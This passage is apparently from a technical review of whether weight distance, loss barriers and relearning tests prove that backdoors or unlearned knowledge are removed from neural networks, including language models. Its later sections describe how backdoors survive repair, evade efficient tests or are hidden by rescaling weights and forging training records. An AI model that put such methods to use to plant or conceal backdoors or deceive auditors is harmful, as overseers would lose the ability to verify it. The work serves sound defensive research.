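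D3's main evaluation measures ASR and clean accuracy but does not include a relearning test. Its durability is therefore uncertain, because other methods with low ASR in the same comparison have failed such tests. FT-SAM had an average ASR of 3.9% in that comparison, but Min and colleagues measured an average of 87% after relearning. SAU had an average of 1.0%, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured 78% after relearning. D3 moves the weights farther than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the published results do not show that models whose weights moved farther kept the backdoor out for longer.

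### Distance in the directions that matter

Zhu, Wei and colleagues use a more selective kind of distance in their own repair, BI-BAU. Let θ_b be the backdoored weights and θ the current ones. They calculate

(θ_b − θ)ᵀF(θ_b − θ),

where F is the Fisher information matrix, an estimate of how strongly movement in each direction affects the model's predictions on a chosen dataset. A large movement counts for little if those predictions hardly depend on it.

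BI-BAU penalises this distance on clean images, to protect the abilities the defender wants to keep, and rewards it on images altered to imitate the backdoor, to change the model where the backdoor is likely to be. The ideal repair would have a small distance on the clean images and a large one on the altered images, regardless of its ordinary weight distance from the poisoned model.

Across four attacks, basic training on altered images reduced the average attack success rate to 5.3%, but relearning raised it to 65.7%. The full method reduced the rate to 1.6%, and relearning raised it only to 5.5%. Most of the gain in durability came from two additions, a reward for selective distance and a limit on how much the altered images could change. Because the researchers added both together, the experiment does not show how much the distance reward contributed by itself.

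Across all ten attacks, the better version of BI-BAU had an average ASR of 3.9% before relearning and 12.5% afterwards. It was the most durable of the repairs that did not use the true triggers, but clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Under an attack designed to entangle the backdoor with the clean task, clean accuracy fell by about 18 points.

### Language and vision-language models

The experiments so far used image classifiers and encoders, and Min and colleagues left language models to future work. Later studies have tested repairs on larger models, but mostly with methods other than interpolating between the backdoored and repaired weights.

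Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They worked with models that describe images and answer questions about them, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attacks targeted the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model, and made the model produce a set phrase in response to triggered images.

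The repair, OrthoPurify, needs the base model's weights and a few clean examples, but not the trigger. It first fine-tunes the base model on the clean examples for a few steps to see which directions clean training moves the weights in. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the suspect adapter's weight change, and subtracts the part of the change that lies in any direction nearly perpendicular to the clean ones.

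Yang and colleagues compared this with subtracting the same number of directions that best matched honest training. For the BadNets attack, removing the three unusual directions lowered the ASR from 99.4% to 0%. Those directions contained 3.4% of the squared length of the weight change, so the repair moved the weights by about 18% (√0.034) of the distance that fine-tuning had moved them. Removing the three best-matched directions moved the weights by about 39% of that distance, but left an ASR of 83.8% and made the model's captions worse.

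In all six attacks tested, the repair that removed the unusual directions changed the weights less than the other repair did, and it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. The other repair left some of the backdoor in place in four of the six. Choosing the repair that moved the weights farther from the poisoned model would therefore have been wrong in those four cases.

Yang and colleagues also ran a relearning test on two attacks, with between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR after OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. They interpret this as evidence that the OrthoPurify model had to relearn the backdoor from scratch. The comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so it does not show whether the OrthoPurify model learned the backdoor as slowly as a clean model would.

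A repair can also fail because it changes the wrong part of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) examined a backdoor planted in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Two repair methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, did not reliably remove it. The survey concludes that the success of such repairs depends strongly on where in the model the backdoor is. A large total weight distance would be weak evidence that the backdoor is gone if the embedding layer had barely changed.

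Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender has already found the trigger. They compare a language model's activations with and without the trigger, estimate a backdoor direction, and edit the weights so that they no longer add to the activations in that direction. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% on attacks that made the model insert malicious code.

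But the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing it without protecting those directions made the model more likely to comply with such requests, so the full method preserves four of the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues judged their repair by attack success rate (ASR), general ability, safety and effect on ordinary outputs. None of these measures shows whether the backdoor would return after further training.

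Finding one trigger may not be enough if there are several. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a repair that installs a known, harmless backdoor to displace an unknown one, then removes the known one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. In a harder test with up to four backdoors in one model, removing one that the defender knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others. A relearning test or interpolation path based only on the known trigger could have missed the eight that survived.

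## Do distance and barriers show that training data were forgotten?

Neither distance nor a barrier reliably shows that training data were forgotten. In small image classifiers, models that moved farther from the original during unlearning resisted relearning better, and barriers also predicted this resistance, but less reliably. In language models, distance is a much weaker predictor, and most unlearned models have no barrier between them and the original.

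### Why unlearning gives a cleaner test

Unlearning is the best controlled setting for studying recovery because the forget set is an exact list. Retraining from scratch without the listed examples gives a clean reference model for comparison. No such reference exists for removing a whole topic from a language model, because nobody can list every example that taught the topic. The model may also infer some of the removed facts from the remaining training data.

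As with backdoors, the relearning test requires a clean model for comparison. Unlearning has failed only if the unlearned model regains more than the clean model does under the same training. Siddiqui et al. (NeurIPS 2025) could make this comparison because they used image classifiers small enough to retrain.

### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui et al. trained ResNet-18 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 of them. In one version of the experiment all 500 were airplanes, and in another they came from all ten classes.

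The experimenters chose atypical airplane images, which models tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. A model retrained without a typical airplane photograph will almost certainly still recognise it, so high accuracy on typical images doesn't show whether a model remembers them. The retrained model classified just under 50% of the atypical airplanes correctly.

Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. In the relearning test, each model trained for ten more epochs at a low learning rate on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added. The experimenters measured accuracy on the forgotten images they had not added.

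Even with no forgotten images in the training data, accuracy on those images rose from about 50% to nearly 100% for methods such as SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling. The retrained model's accuracy did not change. If training on the retain set alone could teach the missing images from scratch, the retrained model would have learned them too, so the information must have survived in the unlearned models' weights. The pattern also held for the larger ResNet-34 and for CIFAR-100.

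### Distance and barriers as predictors

To find out why some methods did better on the relearning test, Siddiqui et al. measured the weight distance between the original model and each unlearned one. The methods that failed the test had barely moved the weights. Two methods that did better, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, had moved them farther. Both fine-tune the model on the retain set while pushing its weights towards zero.

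The results along the straight paths were similar. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, although both had started from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse also produced barriers, while SCRUB did not.

The experimenters then separated the models on purpose, in three ways:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.
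- Weight Dist Reg keeps the loss on the retain set low while maximising the distance from the original model.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), adapted from Lubana and colleagues, raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the model farthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT created the largest barrier of any method, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than those two. Siddiqui et al. concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does. They suggest that CBFT falls short because it works through the model's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly.

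These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the distance also changed the resistance. They also include a relearning test, which was missing for D3, the repair that maximises distance from a backdoored model. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy, so part of the added resistance may have come from general damage to the model.

The distance a model moves under Weight Distortion may also just indicate how much of the model had to be rebuilt. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves it about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66 units, in a direction unrelated to the forget set. Fine-tuning then has to rebuild whatever the noise destroyed, using only retained data. If the distance only reflects this rebuilding, moving the same distance without rebuilding anything would not help.

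### A score for where the weights moved

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reply that the location of the change matters more than its size. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is higher when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

Take a layer with weights W. Let fⱼ be the typical size of its j-th input on forget-set text, and rⱼ the typical size on retain-set text. The importance of each weight to the two sets is

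F_ij = |W_ij| × fⱼ / (rⱼ + ε) and R_ij = |W_ij| × rⱼ / (fⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Let D_ij be the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight. Then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, calculated over all the selected layers together.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, both equal to 1. The first input has size 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the sizes are reversed for the second input. Ignoring ε, F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a score of about 0.94, and changing only the second gives about −0.94. Changing both equally gives a score of zero, however large the change.

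The score relies on the fact that training cannot change a weight whose input is inactive, as in the linear model whose fine-tuning data omitted the cue. If an input is inactive on retained text, a change to its weights should therefore survive training on that text. This argument is weaker when the relearning data include forgotten examples, because these activate the input again.

FRAG is also fast. It took 25 seconds on a language model with a billion weights, while the shortest relearning test took about 30 minutes.

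### Noise that looks like durable forgetting

The clearest evidence against using distance to show forgetting comes from a control experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared their unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), with adding random noise to every weight in the feed-forward blocks. FRP sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set and matter less for the retain set. The experiment used WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

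| Model | Distance from original | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | FRAG × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.3% | 58.1% | – |
| Noise | 403.8 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 0.394 |
| FRP | 443.4 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 9.198 |
| RMU | 26.3 | 47.9% | 55.2% | 0.185 |

The noise moved the model almost as far as FRP did, but the model forgot almost nothing. Its accuracy did not rise in the relearning test because there was nothing to recover. Distance and recovery alone would therefore have wrongly suggested durable unlearning. The model's FRAG score was low because the noise had changed the weights for both kinds of text alike.

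Subtracting the retain-set term is essential, because with cos(F, D) alone the noise would have scored about 38% and FRP 22%. Even the full score doesn't measure forgetting, because the noise scored higher than RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten material and had at least lowered accuracy by ten points before relearning. FRP reduced the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

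### How well the two scores predict relearning

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues ran a broader comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, using Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They measured memory by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that recites the whole answer unaided scores close to 1.

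They applied five unlearning methods to forget sets of three sizes, giving 30 checkpoints, and excluded models that had collapsed. For the relearning test, they trained each model for one epoch on the forget and retain sets together. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the rise in extraction strength, which would be −1 for a perfect predictor of resistance.

| Checkpoints | Distance | FRAG |
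|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 not made with FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRP follows the same principle as FRAG, so a good score for FRP could have been circular. In the last row, which excludes FRP, FRAG still did much better than distance.

The paper's published scores for individual checkpoints support a smaller advantage for FRAG. Ranking all 30 checkpoints by those scores reproduces the −0.36 for distance but gives only about −0.60 for FRAG. Rounding in the published scores is too small to explain the difference.

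FRAG's success also comes mostly from a difference between two broad kinds of edit. FRP and an earlier method, Selective Pruning, set chosen weights to zero, and their models generally regained less. The other 18 checkpoints came from three methods that adjust weights by ordinary training. Among these, the published FRAG scores have almost no correlation with recovery (about +0.1), and distance correlates with it in the wrong direction (about +0.4). Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates the two kinds much better than it ranks models within the second.

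RMU and NPO on the smaller Llama model are a good example. NPO trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as responses to avoid. Averaged over the three forget sets, the results were:

| Method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Recovery is the rise in extraction strength, averaged over relearning on the forget set, the retain set and both together. RMU moved 3% farther than NPO but recovered more than three times as much. Ranking the two methods by either distance or FRAG would have given the wrong order.

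### When the clean reference is close by

The retrained models in the same experiments are even harder to reconcile with the idea that models farther from the original are safer. On the smaller Llama model, these clean references, which had never seen the forget set, were only 2.8 to 3.3 units from the original, while the FRP models were about 111 units away. Yet the references resisted relearning best. When the relearning data included both sets, their extraction strength rose by at most 0.010, compared with 0.035 to 0.059 for the FRP models.

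The difference from the image experiments probably comes from how the reference models were made. Siddiqui et al. retrained their classifier from random weights, whereas a TOFU reference is fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the original, without a small part of the fine-tuning data. Starting from the same model keeps the two close, so a large distance from the original may mean unlearning has overshot.

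Barriers were even less useful in this setting. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured the barrier between the original model and each of 42 checkpoints made with FRP or the three training-based methods. It was 0.000 for all of them, including those that relearned almost everything. Only Selective Pruning produced barriers, from 0.076 to 0.387, and it resisted relearning less well than FRP.

The loss can change along a path even when there is no barrier. Cheng and Amiri followed straight paths from original to unlearned language models and found that forgetting was concentrated in parts of the path. For long stretches, the interpolated models behaved much like the original. On MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, the models first stopped repeating the text they were meant to forget and later lost the ability to answer questions about it. A model that had moved just far enough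 to stop quoting the text might therefore still retain the knowledge, and its distance from the original would not show which stage it had reached.

### One basin, very different privacy

Knowing that models share a basin also reveals little about what they have forgotten. Cheng and Amiri joined pairs of unlearned models by paths and scored the models along them. For two models unlearned with RMU on the news articles, the scores for repeating the forgotten text and answering questions about it were nearly constant along the path, but the privacy-leakage score ran from −100 to +100.

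This score measures how easily an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data, compared with a retrained model. The best value is zero, and large positive or negative values mean that the model treats the text differently from a model that never saw it. So two models from the same smooth region could have the same forgetting scores but very different privacy risks. In a second example, a drug-interaction classifier's accuracy on the forget set was stable along the path, while its accuracy on the retained data varied widely.

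Leaving a basin also does not show that a model forgot more. Cheng and Amiri unlearned the same data with the same method but varied the training recipe, using curriculum learning, which chooses the order in which the model sees examples, and second-order optimisation, which uses information about the curvature of the loss. They then measured the barrier in forget-set scores between the resulting models.

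| How the two models were unlearned | Mean barrier | Largest barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordinary recipe, different random seeds | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both with curriculum learning | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both with second-order optimisation | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with and one without curriculum learning | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One first-order and one second-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Pairs with different recipes had barriers almost three times as high as pairs that differed only in the random seed. Cheng and Amiri conclude that changing the recipe alone can lead to a different basin. They give no cutoff for when two basins count as separate, but the result still shows that a barrier can reflect the unlearning recipe rather than how well the unlearning worked.

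The path between two unlearned models could be smooth even when unlearning had failed. With 8 billion weights and a forget set of 10% of the data, the largest barrier between two unlearned models was zero, but these models had unlearned badly. With 1 billion weights and a forget set of 1%, the largest barrier was 18.1.

### Connection to a retrained model

Since distance from the original model is ambiguous, a defender with a clean reference might check whether the unlearned model is in the reference's basin. Cheng and Amiri tested this on TOFU using straight paths between unlearned and retrained models. For most unlearning methods, the two models were not smoothly connected on the forgetting scores, even when both scored equally well. NPO was the only exception, and they conclude that it alone works similarly to retraining.

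The negative results fit the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues about barriers and mechanisms. The conclusion about NPO does not follow from that conjecture, because a missing barrier is much weaker evidence than a barrier. In the experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, NPO was not equivalent to retraining. After relearning on both sets, extraction strength on the smaller Llama model rose by an average of 0.205 for NPO and 0.007 for the retrained models. The two studies used different NPO checkpoints, so this result casts doubt on the conclusion about NPO but does not directly refute it.

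The choice of score also affects what counts as a barrier. One of the forgetting scores on TOFU is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models give similarly distributed answers. A modest change in the answers can move the p-value from near 0 to near 1, so a sudden dip in it is weaker evidence of a boundary than a jump in loss.

Weight distance to the retrained reference model is no better at showing whether data were forgotten. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) trained face classifiers on photographs of 105 celebrities, made them forget one person at a time, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. For ResNet-18, the average distance between the unlearned and retrained models was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six unlearning methods. By design, the retrained models recognised none or almost none of the forgotten person's photographs.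 Models unlearned with Random Labels had exactly the same accuracy on those photographs, but accuracy was 89 percentage points higher with UNSIR.

Geometry could explain why the distances hardly differ. The original and retrained models were trained separately and lie far apart, so a short movement during unlearning barely changes the distance between them. For example, if they are 31.5 units apart and unlearning moves the original model 3 units in a perpendicular direction, the new distance is √(31.5² + 3²), or about 31.6. For a vision transformer fine-tuned from a pretrained model, the distances did vary, but the method whose models were closest to the reference left an 18-point gap in forget-set accuracy, while the method whose models were farthest away left almost none.

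### Is one retrained model a fair standard?

A single retrained model is a poor standard for a model's location in weight space, though it is a fair one for behaviour. Models retrained without the data from different random weights usually have a loss barrier between them, so a defender who tested one against the other would wrongly conclude that a clean model had failed. If both start from the same pretrained model, there is usually no barrier between them, but many models that have forgotten nothing are also connected to them in this way.

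A fairer geometric test would compare the unlearned model with several retrained models. If the retrained models are typically 30 units apart, the defender would check whether the unlearned model is much more than 30 units from them. Khilar similarly uses clean fine-tunes to decide whether a change in weights is unusual. The test takes a lot of computation because each reference model must be retrained separately.

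Unlearning also needs to be tested on several starting models. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 with 75 seeds and ran unlearning ten times on each model. One method, SSD, gives the same result every time it is run on the same model. Across different starting models, though, the variance of its forget-set accuracy averaged 455, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The accuracy of retrained models usually varied less. A study with one starting model could therefore report a success that would not hold for another.

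For models trained in stages, the reference is less well defined. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider unlearning methods that use only the forget set. They prove for a linear model that two copies trained on the same data in different orders move apart when the same method is applied to both. With gradient ascent, which deliberately raises the loss on the forget set, the difference between their weights after t steps is

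Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix, Δ₀ is the difference at the start and M depends on the step size and the forget set. With a single weight and M = 0.1, each step makes the difference 10% larger, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size. The two copies cannot both end up matching one retrained model.

Their experiments on Llama and Qwen models found the same dependence on order. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, varying the position of the one to be forgotten. For a Llama model with a billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the forgotten responses by 7.9 if the model had learned them first and by only 0.2 if it had learned them last. The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain set, but it means that a defender who does not know the training order may be using the wrong reference.

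Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise the more basic objection that a model's weights cannot show whether particular data were used to train it. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can produce nearly the same average. Replacing every batch that contains a forgotten example with one that doesn't can therefore lead to practically the same weights.

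Suppose the publisher asks its supplier to remove some licensed questions from the geography model. The supplier could return the same weights with a forged training record that leaves the questions out. Measuring the model's distance to a retrained model would not expose the forgery, and Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the supplier carried out a suitable procedure. This problem is decisive if the publisher needs proof of which data were used, but matters less if it wants to know whether the model can still answer the questions, which a relearning test can address directly.

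### Resistance or collapse?

A relearning test can itself mislead, because a ruined model also fails to regain what it lost. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to tell the difference. For each weight, they measure how sensitive the model's loss on a collection of texts is to that weight:

sᵢ(θ) = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)².

They then compare the original model, θ, with the unlearned one, θ′:

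change = 100% × ‖s(θ) − s(θ′)‖ / ‖s(θ)‖.

They calculate this for the material to be forgotten, related material that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. A targeted edit should affect the material to be forgotten most and generic text hardly at all.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied the measure to Llama-3.1-8B models after unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They then gave 11 of the models the same amount of relearning, and the results fell into three groups.

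| Methods | Change on forgotten material | Change on generic text | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

The first and last groups regained almost nothing. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had barely changed the model, so it still had the knowledge and had nothing to regain. GA, GD and LoKU+FILA had damaged it so badly that it was close to guessing on the forgotten questions and did much worse than before on general ones. Ranking the methods by recovery alone would have put both failed groups ahead of RMU, which regained 27.4 points.

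No method in this comparison combined a targeted change with strong resistance. Among all 11 models, those whose sensitivity to the forgotten material had changed more tended to regain more (rank correlation 0.65). We would expect the opposite if a larger internal change meant more lasting removal, although sensitivity differs from weight distance.

The change on generic text is a useful warning of collapse, but the estimates can be noisy. For GA, the estimated change was 15.3%, with a margin of error of 16.1 points because the experimenters averaged only three text samples. The same method can also fall into different categories on different models. RMU made a partly targeted change to the Llama models, affected related material at least as much as the forgotten material in Zephyr-7B, and hardly changed Qwen3-32B.

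A very small change can also be the correct result. On TOFU, where the model learned the invented biographies through brief fine-tuning, most methods produced almost no change on this measure. Ataee and Triantafillou note that removing such a shallow addition may require little change, so the defender cannot use the measure to tell successful removal from doing nothing. The defender has to check the model's answers before and after relearning, and compare both sets with the retrained model's.

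## Can these measures serve as security evidence?

Weight distance and loss barriers can help an investigation, but they cannot certify a model as clean when its supplier may be dishonest, because the supplier can change both without changing the model's answers. Cryptographic checks and training records are stronger evidence where the defender can get them.

### What a security test needs

A security test has to support a more specific claim than "the model is clean," which is too vague to test. For example, the claim could be that, on 500 questions containing "Quartz ledger:", the repaired model repeats the user's mistake no more often than a clean model does.

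The defender also needs to know how often the test is wrong, and a measured error rate applies only to cases like those used to measure it. Zhong and Raghunathan compared their method with BEAT, an earlier detector of triggered inputs. They set BEAT to flag 2% of ordinary inputs, drawn from a varied mix of conversations that included attempted jailbreaks. BEAT then caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts in five poisoned models, while their method caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's original evaluation reported different results. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the difference to the clean data, because that evaluation used only 100 short prompts.

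These rates are for single inputs. To judge whole models, the defender needs a rate measured on many clean models, like the 2.2% that Bulut measured on 320.

The test must also work against an attacker who knows about it. Raw distance and barrier height fail this requirement even in a network with two weights.

### One function in two places

Take the network

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x),

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights (2, 3), the network multiplies every positive input by 6 and returns zero for every negative one. With weights (20, 0.3), it does exactly the same. The distance between the two sets of weights is √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18.2. Their midpoint is (11, 1.65), which multiplies positive inputs by 18.15 instead of 6. If 6 is the right answer, there is a high barrier between two identical functions.

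The same trick works with any positive factor c. The weights (2c, 3/c) always give the same function, and the midpoint between them and (2, 3) multiplies positive inputs by

6(1 + c)² / (4c),

which grows without limit as c increases. Meanwhile, the weights (2, −3) are only 6 units from (2, 3), but they turn every positive output negative. The nearer network behaves in the opposite way and the farther one behaves identically.

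Rescaling undermines these measures most when they are used to verify recovery. A rescaled copy of a compromised model can be far from the original, with a loss barrier between them on triggered data, even though both have the same attack success rate (ASR). A defender who treated distance or a barrier as proof of repair would accept the copy, which is still compromised.

### Alignment and teleportation

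The usual answer is to align the models before comparing them. Instead of the raw distance, the defender looks for

min ‖A − g(B)‖,

where g ranges over the known weight symmetries of the architecture. In the example, the defender can rescale each network until its two weights are equal. Both then become (√6, √6), or about (2.45, 2.45), and the distance and the barrier disappear. For larger networks, the defender also has to match the neurons.

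The publisher should align two models before making any claim about the distance between them, but alignment removes only the symmetries that the method covers. For example, loss barriers between independently trained language models shrank much further when researchers went beyond reordering neurons. A supplier who fine-tunes honestly has no obvious reason to rescale or reorder the network, so if the publisher has to realign a supplier's model heavily to bring it near the base, the publisher should ask why.

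Weights can also move a long way while the model's behaviour stays the same only on some data. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, use such movements, which they call teleportation, to protect privacy after unlearning. Someone who has the model from before and after unlearning can subtract one from the other. The difference can reveal which examples the model was meant to forget, and sometimes enough to reconstruct them. WARP therefore looks for weights θ that make

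(total squared gradient on the forget set) − β‖θ − θ₀‖²

as small as possible, where θ₀ is the original model and β sets how strongly the method rewards distance. It also limits how far the loss on the retain set may rise.

In the main version, WARP finds the directions that account for most (typically 95% to 99%) of the variation in each layer's inputs on retained data. It then removes the part of each weight update that would act on those directions. The model's answers on retained data stay nearly the same, but its answers to other inputs may change. Across six unlearning methods, WARP reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 92% when the attacker had the weights.

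A developer can therefore increase distance directly while keeping the accuracy a customer would normally check, and may have an honest reason to do so. Maheri and colleagues designed the method for privacy, so their results don't show whether a backdoor would survive the increase in distance.

### Attackers who know the method

Several studies have tested attackers who prepared for a detection method or a repair. The table covers the main methods from the earlier sections where there is a result or a clear gap.

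| Study | Method | Attacker tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Detection from the words that the weight change affects | Knew the method | Some attackers defeated it |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Detection of inputs along the directions of weight change | None in the main experiments | They accept that an informed attacker could evade it |
| Bulut | Detection from changes in output probabilities | None who tried to hide the changes | – |
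| Zhao and colleagues | Repair along a curve | Knew the method | ASR of 3.8% after repair |
| Peng, Yang and colleagues | Repair with TSC | Prepared for the first curve only | ASR of 1.6–7.3% |
| Karim and colleagues | Repair by flattening the loss | Knew the method | ASR of 7% or less |
| Wei and colleagues | Repair with D3 | Made the backdoor harder to remove | ASR of 1.2% and 2.7% |
| Zhu, Hu and colleagues | Repair of merged models | Entangled clean and backdoor features | ASR of 2.4% |
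| Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Repair with BI-BAU | Entangled the backdoor with the clean task | Clean accuracy fell by about 18 points |

Researchers have tested the repairs against prepared attackers more often than they have tested the detectors. However, the ASRs in the table were measured just after the repair, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return. The researchers also chose the attackers, and a method that withstands one attacker may fail against a better one.

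### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors defeat every efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

One backdoor construction works on any classifier, but its guarantee holds only against an auditor who can query the model without examining its weights. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and overrides the model's answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with the weights. An auditor who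 reads the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The other result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The hidden units compute cosines in one kind (random Fourier features) and ReLU in the other. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard.

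For these simple networks, the result rules out every geometric test that an auditor could run in a reasonable time. If sharpness or barrier height separated backdoored models from clean ones noticeably better than chance, the auditor could use it to solve a problem assumed to be hard. Nobody can therefore promise an efficient test that works on every kind of network. The result does not extend to deep networks with trained hidden layers, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in the publisher's language model would be undetectable.

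*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the rule defining a trigger cannot be cryptographically hard to learn if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The supplier's training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule.

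Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard.

This offers the publisher little help with detection, because the publisher would need labelled examples of triggered inputs and so would already have to know about the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

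### A relearning test has a budget

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a model's behaviour does not determine how it responds to further training. They can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes it. Fine-tuning such a model on clean data would leave any backdoor in place, and a relearning test based on gradient descent would never bring back a suppressed one.

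Less extreme versions are practical. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study ways to slow down harmful fine-tuning. For a convex loss, the best standard method is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε)

steps, where θ₀ is the starting model, θ* is the minimum and L limits the curvature of the loss. A defender could try to increase the distance or the curvature. Rosati and colleagues argue that the distance is naturally small in fine-tuning and that attempts to increase it have not worked well, so they increase the curvature.

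The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. It was tested on a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model exceeded 60% accuracy on questions about the unlearned material after 20 to 120 steps of relearning, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, training broke down after about 10 steps at every learning rate tested. Only the model with SpecDef passed the relearning test, although SpecDef had not removed any more knowledge and the two models gave nearly the same answers before relearning.

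SpecDef makes relearning harder but not impossible, because an attacker who knows about the change can restore normal training by enlarging the model. In a small language model with SpecDef in every layer, this took about 4 times as many weights when α was 100,000 and 10 times as many when α was 10 million.

A defender can guard against this mistake by also training the repaired model on a simple, harmless new task. SpecDef slows training on all data, so if the model learns this task more slowly than normal, the relearning test is inconclusive.

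Even without such tricks, the result can depend on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues had models relearn the same biology questions after several kinds of unlearning, including TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering. Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, or after 510 steps if it never did.

| Model | Before relearning | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
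|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 60.9% after 126 | 63.8% after 66 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 62.5% after 40 | 63.4% after 30 |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 65.1% after 30 | 62.9% after 20 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR seems to have removed the knowledge almost permanently, but at a rate ten times as high, most of it came back in 66 steps.

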